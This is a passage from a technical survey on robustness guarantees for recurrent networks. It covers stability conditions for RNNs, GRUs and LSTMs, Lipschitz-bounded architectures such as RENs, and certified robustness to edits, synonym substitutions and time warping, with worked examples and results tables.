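*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2022) was an early application to classifiers. It combined Lipschitz bounds for stable RNNs with Voronoi cells, which divide a space according to the nearest of several reference points. The label doesn't change as long as the disturbed output stays in its cell. Under the contraction bound above, an output at distance m from the edge of its cell stays inside for any per-step disturbance smaller than m(1 − r)/(‖W_out‖·‖W_x‖), however long the sequence. Liu and colleagues tested their own bounds on handwritten digits and on maps with clouds.

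### Incremental stability and incremental gain

Control engineers have two standard ways to state such guarantees, and these use different distances. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, define incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS, by

```
‖h_t^a − h_t^b‖ ≤ β(‖h_0^a − h_0^b‖, t) + γ(max over s of ‖x_s^a − x_s^b‖)
```

The term β accounts for the difference between the starting states and shrinks to zero as t grows. The function γ is zero when the inputs are identical and increases with the maximum per-step distance between them. For a plain RNN with r below 1, β is r^t times the starting difference, and γ multiplies the input distance by ‖W_x‖/(1 − r). In general, γ can be nonlinear, like a square root, so δISS does not always give a Lipschitz constant, but it does ensure that small disturbances have small effects at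 every sequence length.

Ordinary input-to-state stability (ISS) is weaker because it only limits the size of the state. Consider the update

```
h_t = min(0.6, ReLU(3·(h_{t-1} + x_t) − 1.4))
```

which two ReLU units can compute. Without input the state always returns to 0, and it never exceeds 0.6 after the first step, so the network is ISS. But if every input is 0.2, a run that starts at 0 stays at 0 and a run that starts at 0.6 stays at 0.6. The network never forgets where it started, so it is not δISS.

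The incremental ℓ2 gain uses the summed Euclidean distance for both inputs and outputs. A network has an incremental gain of at most γ, now a number, if any two runs from the same starting state satisfy

```
√(Σ_t ‖Δy_t‖²) ≤ γ·√(Σ_t ‖Δx_t‖²)     for every length T
```

A bound on the incremental gain is a Lipschitz bound from whole input sequences to whole output sequences. It also limits the change in the last output, but only relative to the Euclidean distance between the input sequences. If a sensor has a fixed tolerance at each step, that distance can reach √T times the tolerance over T steps. An incremental gain of 10 alone would therefore allow the last of 10,000 outputs to move by 1,000 times the tolerance. A bound from contraction or δISS is more useful for such a sensor.

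### Conditions for GRUs and LSTMs

Gated networks need more elaborate conditions. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derived one for the GRU. Let ‖·‖ now be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a matrix, and let f̄, r̄ and ḡ be upper bounds on the forget gate, the reset gate and the size of the candidate. For inputs and starting states between −1 and 1, a difference between two states grows in one step by a factor of at most

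```
f + (1 − f)·‖R_g‖·(r̄ + ‖R_r‖/4) + (1 + ḡ)·‖R_f‖/4
```

The first term is the share of the old state that the GRU keeps. The middle term is the candidate's response, including the change in the reset gate. The last term comes from the change in the forget gate, whose slope is at most 1/4, multiplied by the largest possible gap between the old state and the candidate. The factor is below 1 for every f up to f̄ if

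```
‖R_g‖·(r̄ + ‖R_r‖/4) + (1 + ḡ)·‖R_f‖ / (4·(1 − f̄)) < 1
```

This is their condition for δISS, rearranged. For ordinary ISS, ‖R_g‖·r̄ < 1 is enough.

Many contracting networks fail the δISS condition. Take the one-unit GRU from the previous section, whose forget gate stays between 0.1 and 0.9 and whose candidate depends only on the input. It meets the condition only if the forget gate's recurrent weight is at most 0.2, but bounding the gate and its slope together proves contraction for weights up to 0.55. To hold a value for about a hundred steps, a single unit needs a gate that can reach 0.99, which lowers the condition's limit to 0.02. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) also calls these GRU conditions conservative and attributes this to the worst-case norms.

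Terzi, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini published stability conditions for the LSTM in 2021. We can derive one of the same kind by following a disturbance through the cell state and the hidden state. Let ī and ō be upper bounds on the input and output gates. The cell state then never exceeds c̄ = ī·ḡ/(1 − f̄) if it starts below it, and the LSTM is contracting if

```
ō·(c̄·‖R_f‖/4 + ī·‖R_g‖ + ḡ·‖R_i‖/4)  <  (1 − f̄)·(1 − tanh(c̄)·‖R_o‖/4)
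```

The left side measures how strongly the hidden state feeds back into the cell state and out again. The factor 1 − f̄ on the right is the minimum share of the cell state that the LSTM forgets at each step. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) loosens the ISS condition of Terzi and colleagues by using a refined invariant set, a region the state never leaves once inside.

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, had earlier given a separate limit for each matrix. If the forget gate never exceeds 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights in each row must sum to less than 0.1 for the input and output gates, less than 0.01 for the forget gate, and at most 0.025 for the candidate. Every LSTM within these limits also satisfies the inequality above. Miller and Hardt call the limits fairly restrictive, but enforcing them is easy because it only requires rescaling the rows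 that exceed them after each training step.

For the GRU condition, Bonassi and colleagues instead add to the training objective a penalty that grows when the inequality fails. The penalty does not guarantee that the final weights satisfy the inequality, so this still has to be checked.

### Building the bound into the weights

Revay and colleagues designed a network that satisfies a chosen bound throughout training. Their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has a linear state update and one nonlinear layer:

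```
w_t = φ(D_11 w_t + C_1 h_{t-1} + D_12 x_t + b_w)
h_t = A h_{t-1} + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h
y_t = C_2 h_{t-1} + D_21 w_t + D_22 x_t + b_y
```

The vector w_t appears on both sides of the first equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step. In return, this one layer can reproduce a feed-forward network of any depth.

The proof of the bound uses a quantity V that measures the difference between the states of two runs. It has the form V = ΔhᵀPΔh, where the matrix P makes V positive whenever the states differ. Suppose that at every step

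```
V_t − V_{t-1} ≤ γ·‖Δx_t‖² − ‖Δy_t‖²/γ
```

Summing the inequality over all steps cancels the intermediate values of V. If both runs start from the same state, V starts at zero and cannot end below zero, so the sum of ‖Δy_t‖² is at most γ² times the sum of ‖Δx_t‖². The network therefore has an incremental gain of γ for sequences of any length. For the small network with a = 0.9, V = 0.9·Δh² satisfies the inequality with γ = 10, the smallest possible γ. RNN-SDP uses the same slope limits on the activation function but needs a copy of them for every step, whereas with V the inequality only has to be proved for a single step.

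For a REN, the one-step inequality holds if a certain matrix made from the weights has only positive eigenvalues. Ordinary training could break this condition, so Revay and colleagues build the matrix first, as XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity. This sum has only positive eigenvalues for any square matrix X. Training adjusts X and some other free parameters, and fixed formulas turn them into the weights of a network that meets the bound.

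A version for the small network fits on two lines. Let b be its input weight, and let training adjust two numbers p and q without any limits:

```
a = tanh(p)
b = γ·(1 − |a|)·tanh(q)
```

The incremental gain is at most |b|/(1 − |a|), which is below γ for every p and q. With γ = 5 and a = 0.9, the input weight |b| stays below 0.5. Increasing |a| makes the network retain past inputs for longer, but it also lowers this limit on |b|.

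Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet with a shaker attached to its wing. The error below is the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the true signal, and the sensitivity is the largest that a gradient search found. The figures are for the version whose equilibrium layer has no loops, which makes the layer easier to solve.

| Chosen bound on the gain | Largest sensitivity found | Test error |
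|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

At a bound of 10, the guarantee is at most 14% above the true constant. The network in the last row has no chosen bound but is still contracting, and it predicted slightly better than an LSTM of similar size. Contraction therefore doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy on this task, but a tight gain bound nearly doubled the error. Part of that error may be unavoidable, because an accurate model of a structure that responds strongly to small inputs must do the same. The RENs typically had about a tenth of the sensitivity of an ordinary RNN on the aircraft data and a hundredth on a second benchmark.

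The guarantee assumes that both runs start from the same state. If the starting states differ, the definition allows an extra term of unspecified size. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore consider RENs less suitable for models that restart often.

### Successors since 2025

Solving for w_t at every step makes RENs slow. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the equilibrium layer with an ordinary deep network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This network and the linear part form a loop in which the linear part has a gain below 1, so a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round.

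The new design ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than RENs on five tasks. Its accuracy was similar overall. It did slightly worse on the aircraft data and on small colour photographs read one pixel at a time, and better at estimating the state of a simulated physical system. Barbara and colleagues also show how to prescribe a Lipschitz bound, but they tested only contracting networks without a prescribed bound. The experiments therefore do not show how much accuracy the new design loses under a tight bound.

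*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) presents a state-space model that alternates linear recurrences with nonlinear layers. Each recurrence has a known gain γ_i and each nonlinear layer a known Lipschitz constant ζ_i. Every block adds its input to its output, so it multiplies the size of a signal by at most 1 + γ_i·ζ_i. The model rescales its final matrix so that the product of these factors over all blocks, together with the first and last matrices, equals the chosen bound. With three blocks and γ_i·ζ_i = 1 in each, the product over the blocks is 8, so the rescaling divides by 8.

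Massai and colleagues define the gain by comparing each input only with the zero input. This is generally weaker than an incremental gain, which compares any two inputs. For L2RU, however, the same product also bounds the incremental gain, because a linear recurrence maps the difference between two inputs to the difference between their outputs, and the nonlinear layers are Lipschitz.

The linear recurrence has two versions. The first can represent almost every linear system that satisfies the bound and has equal numbers of inputs, outputs and states, but it must run step by step. The second uses a diagonal matrix to allow fast parallel computation, but it cannot represent some systems that satisfy the bound. When the task was to copy a linear system with a gain of 3, the first version reached that gain once the bound was somewhat above 3. The diagonal version stayed well below 3 even under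 much looser bounds. A prescribed bound can therefore reduce accuracy even when the target system satisfies it.

On a standard benchmark with two connected water tanks, a complete model built on the first version had a test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train. One built on the second had an error of 0.430 and took 13 seconds. These errors would have ranked about 6th and 16th among the entries at the time. But Massai and colleagues learned the bound during training in this experiment, so the ranking doesn't show how accurate the models are at a prescribed level of robustness.

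Choosing a network's gain is particularly useful when the network controls a machine. If the machine's gain is at most 4, any controller with a gain below 0.25 keeps the loop stable, because signals shrink each time they go around it. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses L2RU networks this way for machines with a known gain.

### Fading memory

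A contracting network can respond only weakly to the distant past. Boyd and Chua gave this idea a general form in 1985 with a distance that discounts old readings:

```
d_w(x, x') = max over k ≥ 0 of  w_k·‖x_{T-k} − x'_{T-k}‖
```

The weights w_k start at 1 and fall towards zero. With w_k = 0.95^k, a change of 1 made 100 steps ago counts as only 0.006. A system has fading memory if its current output is continuous under such a distance. The small network with a = 0.9 is even Lipschitz when w_k = 0.95^k, with constant 1 + 0.9/0.95 + (0.9/0.95)² + … = 19.

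Grigoryeva and Ortega showed in 2018 that if all inputs stay within a fixed range, the choice of weights on past inputs does not affect which systems have fading memory. They also proved that echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed, can approximate any such system as closely as desired. Requiring fading memory therefore still leaves a large class of functions to learn.

For contracting networks, Miller and Hardt calculate how far back the memory reaches. Suppose each step shrinks differences between states by a factor λ, the state changes by at most L_x times a change in the reading, and no reading is larger than B. A network that starts from zero and reads only the last k inputs then comes within ε of the full state if

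```
k ≥ log( L_x·B / ((1 − λ)·ε) ) / log(1/λ)
```

For the small network with inputs of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, the last 66 readings are enough when a = 0.9, and the last 917 when a = 0.99. A feed-forward network that reads a window of this length can therefore replace the recurrent one.

A contracting network can still preserve a reading exactly for a fixed time. For example, a hundred hidden units can pass readings along like a queue and output each one a hundred steps later. This network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the per-step maximum, and it retains nothing older. Preserving readings for longer in this way takes more units.

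### Where long memory and a single constant conflict

A Lipschitz bound can hold for all lengths even if disturbances do not fade, although Hamelbeck and Schiffer write that none can. Their claim is true of the small network with a = 1, whose constant under the per-step maximum is T. For a counterexample, suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a network stores its first reading, blocks all later ones and returns the stored value. A change in that reading never fades, but the output changes by exactly as much as the reading, so the constant is 1 at every length. The average of all readings is also 1-Lipschitz under the per-step maximum, though changing the older half of a long sequence by 1 still changes the average by 0.5.

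The conflict arises when a network has to turn a graded input into a permanent decision. Suppose that, for every input in a connected set, the output settles on one of finitely many values as T grows, and that this value is not the same for all inputs. Write f_T for the output after T steps and f for the value it settles on. If one constant L worked for every T, then

```
|f(x) − f(x')| = lim |f_T(x) − f_T(x')| ≤ L·d(x, x')
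```

and f would be continuous. As with labels, a continuous f with finitely many values would have to be constant on a connected set, which contradicts the assumption. The Lipschitz constants for different lengths therefore have no common upper bound.

A single tanh unit can make such a decision:

```
h_t = tanh(2·h_{t-1} + x_t),   h_0 = 0
```

If all readings after the first are zero, the state settles near 0.96 when the first reading is positive, settles near −0.96 when it is negative, and stays at 0 when it is 0. At a first reading of 0, the slope of the state with respect to that reading doubles with every step, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 512 for 10 steps and more than 500 billion for 40.

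The network can still be locally robust at every length despite this result. Suppose the first reading is 0.5 and the rest are zero. The worst disturbance lowers every reading by the same amount ε. If ε is at most 0.24, the state starts high enough to keep rising towards a positive value, so its sign is the same for sequences of any length. Only inputs close to the dividing line are fragile. If real inputs are all far enough from that line, the network can retain its decision indefinitely and be robust on all of them, even though its global constant gives no useful bound.

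### What stability costs in accuracy

One reply to the conflict is that most tasks do not need permanent memory. Miller and Hardt tested this by training ordinary RNNs and LSTMs, then retraining them with stability conditions enforced. The tasks were to predict the next notes in Bach chorales, label the words in airline queries, and predict the next word or character of a text. Higher scores are better for the airline queries, and lower scores are better for the other tasks.

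| Task and measure | RNN | Stable RNN | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, bits | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Stability barely reduced the performance of the plain RNNs. Miller and Hardt conclude that when a stable and an unstable network do equally well, either the task does not require long memory or the unstable network does not have it. Stability also barely reduced the LSTM's performance on music and airline queries, but it raised the perplexity on words by 18%. On characters, it removed the LSTM's whole advantage over the plain RNN.

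These gaps probably overstate how much performance networks lose when they are required to contract. Miller and Hardt chose training settings that suited the unconstrained networks and did not retune them for the stable ones. Their LSTM conditions also exclude many contracting LSTMs, and a looser condition would allow more of them. Still, one would expect contraction to hurt performance on language tasks, since a name at the start of a text can matter at the end.

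Requiring a model of a physical system to be contracting can reduce its accuracy if the system's initial state has a lasting effect. In their survey, Bonassi and colleagues advise against enforcing stability on a model of a system with unstable equilibria, because the result may fit poorly. A contracting model suits a tank with an outflow, because the effect of the tank's initial level gradually fades. In a sealed tank that effect persists, so a contracting model whose only input is the inflow would eventually predict the wrong level.

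A contracting network gradually loses information about earlier states, but new measurements can replace it. Revay and colleagues trained a contracting REN to estimate the state of a simulated reaction that spreads along a line, using the known conditions at the ends and one measurement in the middle. Two simulations of the reaction from different starting states did not converge, so the reaction is not contracting. The REN's estimate still converged quickly to the true state from a wrong starting guess, because each new measurement carried information about the true state.

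## Robustness to inserted, deleted, replaced and retimed elements

The bounds in the last three sections compare two sequences step by step, so a single dropped reading can count as a large change. If a signal alternates between 0 and 1, deleting its first reading changes the value at every remaining step by 1. A per-step ball needs a radius of 1 to cover that change, and a ball of that size also contains every other signal of the same length with readings between 0 and 1. Edits can also change the length of a sequence, while interval and linear bounds need a fixed number of inputs.

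When the elements come from a finite alphabet, we can count the edited sequences. For 20 letters over an alphabet of 26, one edit gives:

```
deletions       at most 20
replacements    20 · 25      = 500
insertions      21 · 26 − 20 = 526
```

The subtraction removes duplicates, since inserting an "e" just before or just after an existing "e" gives the same word. Running a network on all 1,046 sequences is easy, but allowing two edits gives about half a million. Real texts are longer, and in the experiments of *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, a single-character edit could turn a news text into as many as 85,686 others.

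Enclosing all these sequences in one box does not work either. If any one letter may change, the smallest box that contains every result allows any letter at each of the 20 positions, so it contains every 20-letter sequence.

Recurrent networks have an advantage here because an edit affects the rest of the run only through the hidden state. After the edit, the network reads the same elements as before, only a step earlier or later, and applies the same update at every step.

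### Following all edited versions at once

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, use this to cover all edited versions of a sentence in one pass. The user of their tool, ARC, lists the allowed edits and the maximum number of each. For every position in the original sentence and every combination of edits made so far, ARC keeps an interval for each hidden unit that contains every value the unit could have.

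The small network with a = 0.9 shows how the merging works for one deletion. Let A_j be the state after the first j elements without a deletion, and B_j an interval that contains every state after the same elements with exactly one deletion:

```
A_j = 0.9·A_{j-1} + x_j
B_j = smallest interval containing  0.9·B_{j-1} + x_j  and  A_{j-1}
```

The first part of B_j covers deletions made earlier. The second covers the deletion of x_j itself, which leaves the state where it was. For the inputs (1, 0.5, 0.2):

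```
A_1 = 1      B_1 = 0
A_2 = 1.4    B_2 = [0.5, 1]
A_3 = 1.46   B_3 = [0.65, 1.4]
```

The three shortened sequences give 0.65, 1.1 and 1.4, so the ends of the last interval are exact. The interval also contains values that no deletion produces. The method saves more computation as the number of edits grows. Removing up to three of 20 elements gives as many as 1,350 shortened sequences, but the method needs only four intervals per step.

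Insertions and replacements add parts to the same recursion, with an interval representing the new element. If all elements lie between 0 and 1, one arbitrary edit to this sequence gives an output between 0.65 and 2.314, and both ends are attainable. For text, the interval for an arbitrary new word would have to contain the vectors of the whole vocabulary, so the bounds would be much looser. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested narrower edits: deleting stop words (common words such as "the" and "to"), duplicating a word, and replacing a word with a synonym.

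The table gives their results for LSTMs that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each row allows up to two edits of each kind. The "truly robust" column comes from running the network on every edited version of each sentence.

| Edits | Training | Accuracy | Truly robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, use synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
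| Delete stop words, use synonyms | ARC | 82.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Duplicate words, use synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| Duplicate words, use synonyms | ARC | 80.2% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | Ordinary | 84.6% | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | ARC | 82.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |

For the ordinarily trained LSTM, the intervals verify almost none of the network's robustness. ARC training minimizes the worst loss that the intervals allow, which makes the network somewhat more robust and far easier to verify but lowers accuracy by two to four points. ARC reached a similar rate, 70.9%, for a bidirectional LSTM when stop words could be deleted and words replaced with synonyms.

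ARC can also certify robustness to many edits. It certified an LSTM on 41.7% of the test sentences against up to five duplications and five synonym substitutions, although the LSTM had been trained to be robust to only two of each. Five of each can produce up to about 10 billion versions of a sentence. Running ARC on the whole test set took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) had earlier tested whether intervals can track information in an LSTM's memory. The LSTM had to report whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The interval method certified all 1,000 test sequences, but these had at most ten words, and the correct answer never depended on the words the attacker could replace.

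### Voting over shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) changes the classifier instead of analysing its weights. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, runs the network on every copy, and returns the most common label. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over random changes to the input.

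Suppose an attacker replaces r elements of x to get x'. If we delete the same positions from both sequences, then with probability p^r all the replaced elements disappear and the two copies are identical. The share of votes for any label can therefore differ by at most 1 − p^r. If μ is the winning label's share at x, it keeps its majority as long as μ − 1 + p^r is at least 1/2, so

```
certified radius = log(3/2 − μ) / log p,   rounded down
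```

Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements. Their proof matches the copies of x and x' that are subsequences of a longest common subsequence. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the radius is 5.

The radius is much larger if the attacker can only delete elements. If x' is x with r elements deleted, random deletion removes those same r elements from x with probability p^r, and the result is then a random copy of x'. The share of dissenting votes at x' is therefore at most (1 − μ)/p^r, which in the example stays below one half for up to 21 deletions.

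The certificate applies only to the voting classifier. A single edit can still change the original network's answer on the full sequence, so anyone relying on the certificate has to deploy the voting classifier. The guarantee is also statistical, because computing μ exactly would require running the network on every possible shortened copy. If the network assigns the same label to 3,800 of 4,000 random copies, μ is at least 0.944 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 5 for p = 0.9. At this confidence level, the procedure can return an invalid radius in up to 5% of cases.

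Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection with MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program file byte by byte. On one of their two data sets, the results were:

| Deletion rate p | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest radius the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
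| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

Without voting, the accuracy was 98.9%. The last column gives the radius for a unanimous vote, log(1/2)/log p, and the median file's radius is close to it in every row. The deletion rate therefore limits the certificates far more than disagreement among the copies does. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the voting classifier was correct and certified at a distance of 128 bytes on 91% of files, using on the order of a thousand runs per file. For a 10-kilobyte file, a certificate of that size covers more than 10^606 other files.

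On the second data set, a rate of 99% again gave a median radius of 68 bytes, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9%.

These experiments did not include a recurrent network. The method uses only a network's outputs, so an RNN could replace MalConv, and it would process the shortened copies faster than full sequences. But the shortened copies must still contain enough information for the task. If a network must detect a single spike, a deletion rate of 90% removes the spike from nine copies in ten, so a plain majority vote will miss it. Small noise on every reading is also a problem, because it counts as replacing every element.

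### Adapting the deletion rate and reducing the cost

A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognizable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the deletion rate with length. For film reviews, one setting deletes 90% of the words in short texts and keeps about 23 words of each longer one, so a 460-word review loses 95%. Because an insertion now changes the deletion rate as well as the text, computing the certificate requires checking every combination of insertion, deletion and replacement counts up to the radius.

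The tests used RoBERTa, a transformer, and counted edits in words. A refined version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of words to keep for each range of text lengths. On spam detection, it raised the average certified radius from 5.0 words, with a fixed deletion rate of 90%, to 12.4, while accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9%. The fixed rate can never certify more than six edits, so some of this gain comes from deleting more words. On film reviews, the average radius rose only from 2.4 to 2.8, and accuracy was 88.1%, against 93.5% for RoBERTa without voting. Each certificate took 5,000 runs of the network and about two seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

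Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed by weakening the guarantee. They calibrate a quick test on a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen share of all future inputs pass the test even though an attacker has flipped their labels. With that share set to 5%, the test certified 56% of a set of photographs using one run per photograph, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 1,950 runs per photograph. Both methods needed another 50 runs to choose the label by vote. Because the guarantee holds only on average over inputs, it could fail consistently on some unusual kind of input. Their framework also allows for inserted and deleted words, but these figures are for small Euclidean changes to images.

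*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies random deletion to a different problem, finding which parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour. It deletes examples from a data set to identify the parts that researchers would still find responsible if a limited number of examples changed.

### A Lipschitz constant per edit

A Lipschitz constant under the Levenshtein distance gives a certificate without sampling. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived one for convolutional text classifiers. Let g(x) be the lead of class y over class z for a string x. Then

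```
|g(x) − g(x')| ≤ ‖w_y − w_z‖ · M(K_1) · … · M(K_l) · M(E) · d(x, x')
```

Here d is the Levenshtein distance and l the number of convolutional layers. The factors follow an edit through the network:

- M(E) is the largest norm of any character's vector, or of the difference between two of them. It bounds how much one edit changes the sequence of vectors.
- M(K_i) is the sum of the norms of the matrices in layer i's filter. Each vector passes through all of these matrices as the filter slides along the text.
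- w_y and w_z are the output weights of the two classes, and the norm of their difference is the dual of the norm used elsewhere.

The certified number of edits is the lead divided by the product of these factors, rounded down. For example, if M(E) = 1.5, there is one layer with M(K_1) = 0.8, and the output weights differ by 2, then the product is 2.4, and with a lead of 5 the certified number of edits is two.

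Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested character-level text classifiers with a single convolutional layer. During training, they divided each layer by its Lipschitz constant so that one edit could change the lead by at most 1. The brute-force column shows the share of texts that a network classifies correctly under every possible single edit.

| Texts | Accuracy | One edit, brute force | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified |
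|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Full film reviews | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| Fake news (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

Each certificate took less than 0.02 seconds, whereas brute force took between 2 seconds and 20 minutes per text, depending on the data. On the film-review sentences, the constraint lowered accuracy to between 63% and 67%, not far above the 56% that a constant answer achieves. The same kind of network reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training, but its bound was then between 129 and 2,850 per edit, too large to certify anything.

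This proof does not carry over directly to recurrent layers. Between layers it uses the ERP distance, which ignores inserted zeros, but a recurrent network keeps updating its state when it reads a zero. The small network returns 1 for (1) and 0.9 for (1, 0), although the ERP distance between these inputs is zero.

A bound for recurrent networks follows more directly from the hidden state. Suppose the recurrent matrix has a norm of at most 1 and the activation is ReLU or tanh, so that no step increases the difference between two states. Let J be the largest distance that a single step can move the state, and V the largest distance between two allowed elements. An insertion adds one step, which moves the state by at most J, and after that both runs read the same elements, so the difference never grows. A deletion is the same in reverse, and a replacement changes the state by at most ‖W_x‖·V.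 Therefore

```
Lipschitz constant per edit  ≤  ‖W_out‖ · max( J, ‖W_x‖·V )
```

For the small network with a = 0.9 and inputs between 0 and 1, the state stays below 10. Reading an element v changes a state h by v − 0.1h, which lies between −1 and 1, so one edit moves the output by at most 1, however long the sequence is. If the output is 8.2 and an alarm is on only while the output is above 5, the alarm stays on after any three edits. Four edits can turn it off. For example, if the last four readings are all 1, replacing them with zeros lowers the output to 4.76.

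Longer memory makes a network more robust to edits. With a = 0.5, one edit can move the output by 1, which is more than half its range because the output never reaches 2. With a = 0.9, the same edit moves it by only a tenth of its range. A network with many units is harder to certify because J can be large compared with the differences between its scores.

### Word vectors and the sentences people write

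Most verifiers for text prove that the label stays the same within a ball around the vectors that represent a sentence's words, rather than within a number of edits. If the ball's radius is smaller than the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour, the proof covers no sentence other than the original. A ball large enough to contain synonyms may also contain unrelated words and many points that represent no word.

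*NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. It proposes building the verified regions from variations of a sentence that keep its meaning, then generating further variations and checking what share of them falls inside the regions. This share measures how far a proof extends to sentences that were not used to build the regions, which cannot be determined from the radius alone.

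An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows a drawback of using balls to represent synonym replacements. They compared ARC with POPQORN, the linear-bound method for LSTMs, on 100 film-review sentences, allowing up to three synonym replacements per sentence. POPQORN handles only balls, so the ball around each word had to reach that word's farthest synonym. On an LSTM with ARC training, ARC certified 67% of the sentences and POPQORN 22%, though POPQORN also crashed on 45%. On an ordinarily trained LSTM, ARC certified 5% and POPQORN 28%, probably because POPQORN's linear bounds are tighter than ARC's intervals. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN almost 13 minutes.

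SAFER (2020) votes over real words instead of balls, running a network on many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of smoothing on a recurrent network, an LSTM that reads film reviews in both directions. With up to two words replaced by synonyms, SAFER certified 86.7% of reviews and ARC 79.6%, but SAFER's certificates are statistical and need thousands of runs. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly replaces words with similar ones to certify large language models.

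Edit distances avoid points that represent no word, but they ignore meaning. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "He likes cat" is one replacement away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word at the first sentence must give all three the same label, so it mislabels at least one. Large certified radii are easier to justify for long texts, where a few words rarely decide the meaning, and for malware, where changing a few bytes rarely makes a harmful program harmless.

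### Stretched and delayed signals

Dynamic time warping assigns zero distance between a signal and any copy stretched by repeating readings, so a network with a Lipschitz bound under this distance must give both the same output. A network that counts its steps, h_t = h_{t-1} + 1, gives them different outputs and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The same is true of any network that measures duration.

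Some useful recurrent networks do satisfy such a bound. One example keeps the largest reading so far:

```
h_t = h_{t-1} + ReLU(x_t − h_{t-1}),   h_0 = 0
```

Dynamic time warping pairs the largest reading of one signal with some reading of the other, and these two readings differ by at most the total distance. The two maxima therefore differ by at most that distance, which makes the network 1-Lipschitz for signals of any length. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds for every signal at a warping distance of less than 0.5 from (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). These signals include the one with an early spike, which is at distance 0, but not the one with no spike, which is at distance 1.

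Early work on trained networks produced attacks and defences without proofs. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, generated adversarial signals along random alignments and trained networks on them. Liu and colleagues describe their 2026 defence as the first certified one for anomaly detection under the dynamic time warping distance. It averages a detector's scores over noisy copies of the signal, so it works with any detector. They leave classification for future work. Because of the sampling, computing each certificate takes longer than running the detector once.

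The certificate relies on the Keogh lower bound, which applies when the warping can pair only steps at most w apart. At each step, the smallest and largest readings of x within w steps form a band around x. Every reading of x' is paired with a reading of x inside the band at that step, so the total amount by which x' leaves the band is at most the warping distance.

Such a bound can turn a Euclidean certificate into one for warping. Let B be the largest Euclidean distance from x to any signal inside the band. A signal within warping distance r of x is then within Euclidean distance r + B. If the label stays the same within Euclidean distance R of x, it also stays the same within warping distance R − B, provided R is larger than B.

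With w = 4, B is about 1.3 for 50 readings of a sine wave of height 1, sampled at 100 points per cycle. The Euclidean distance between the wave and a flat line is 5, so a detector could have a Euclidean certificate larger than B and still tell the two apart. For a single spike of height 1 in a longer quiet signal, the band is wide at nine steps and B is 3. Removing the spike is a Euclidean change of only 1, so no working spike detector can have a Euclidean certificate large enough for this conversion. Liu and colleagues suggest strengthening the guarantees in future work by using more precise lower bounds.

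## Checking by extracted automata and by sampling

An edit can change a sequence's correct label, but when the correct labels follow a known rule, a finite automaton can identify the edits that should preserve it. An automaton can also stand in for the network. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a finite-state machine like the transducers described earlier, except that it accepts or rejects each string instead of writing letters. Many questions that are undecidable for RNNs, including questions about strings of every length, have exact algorithms for DFAs.

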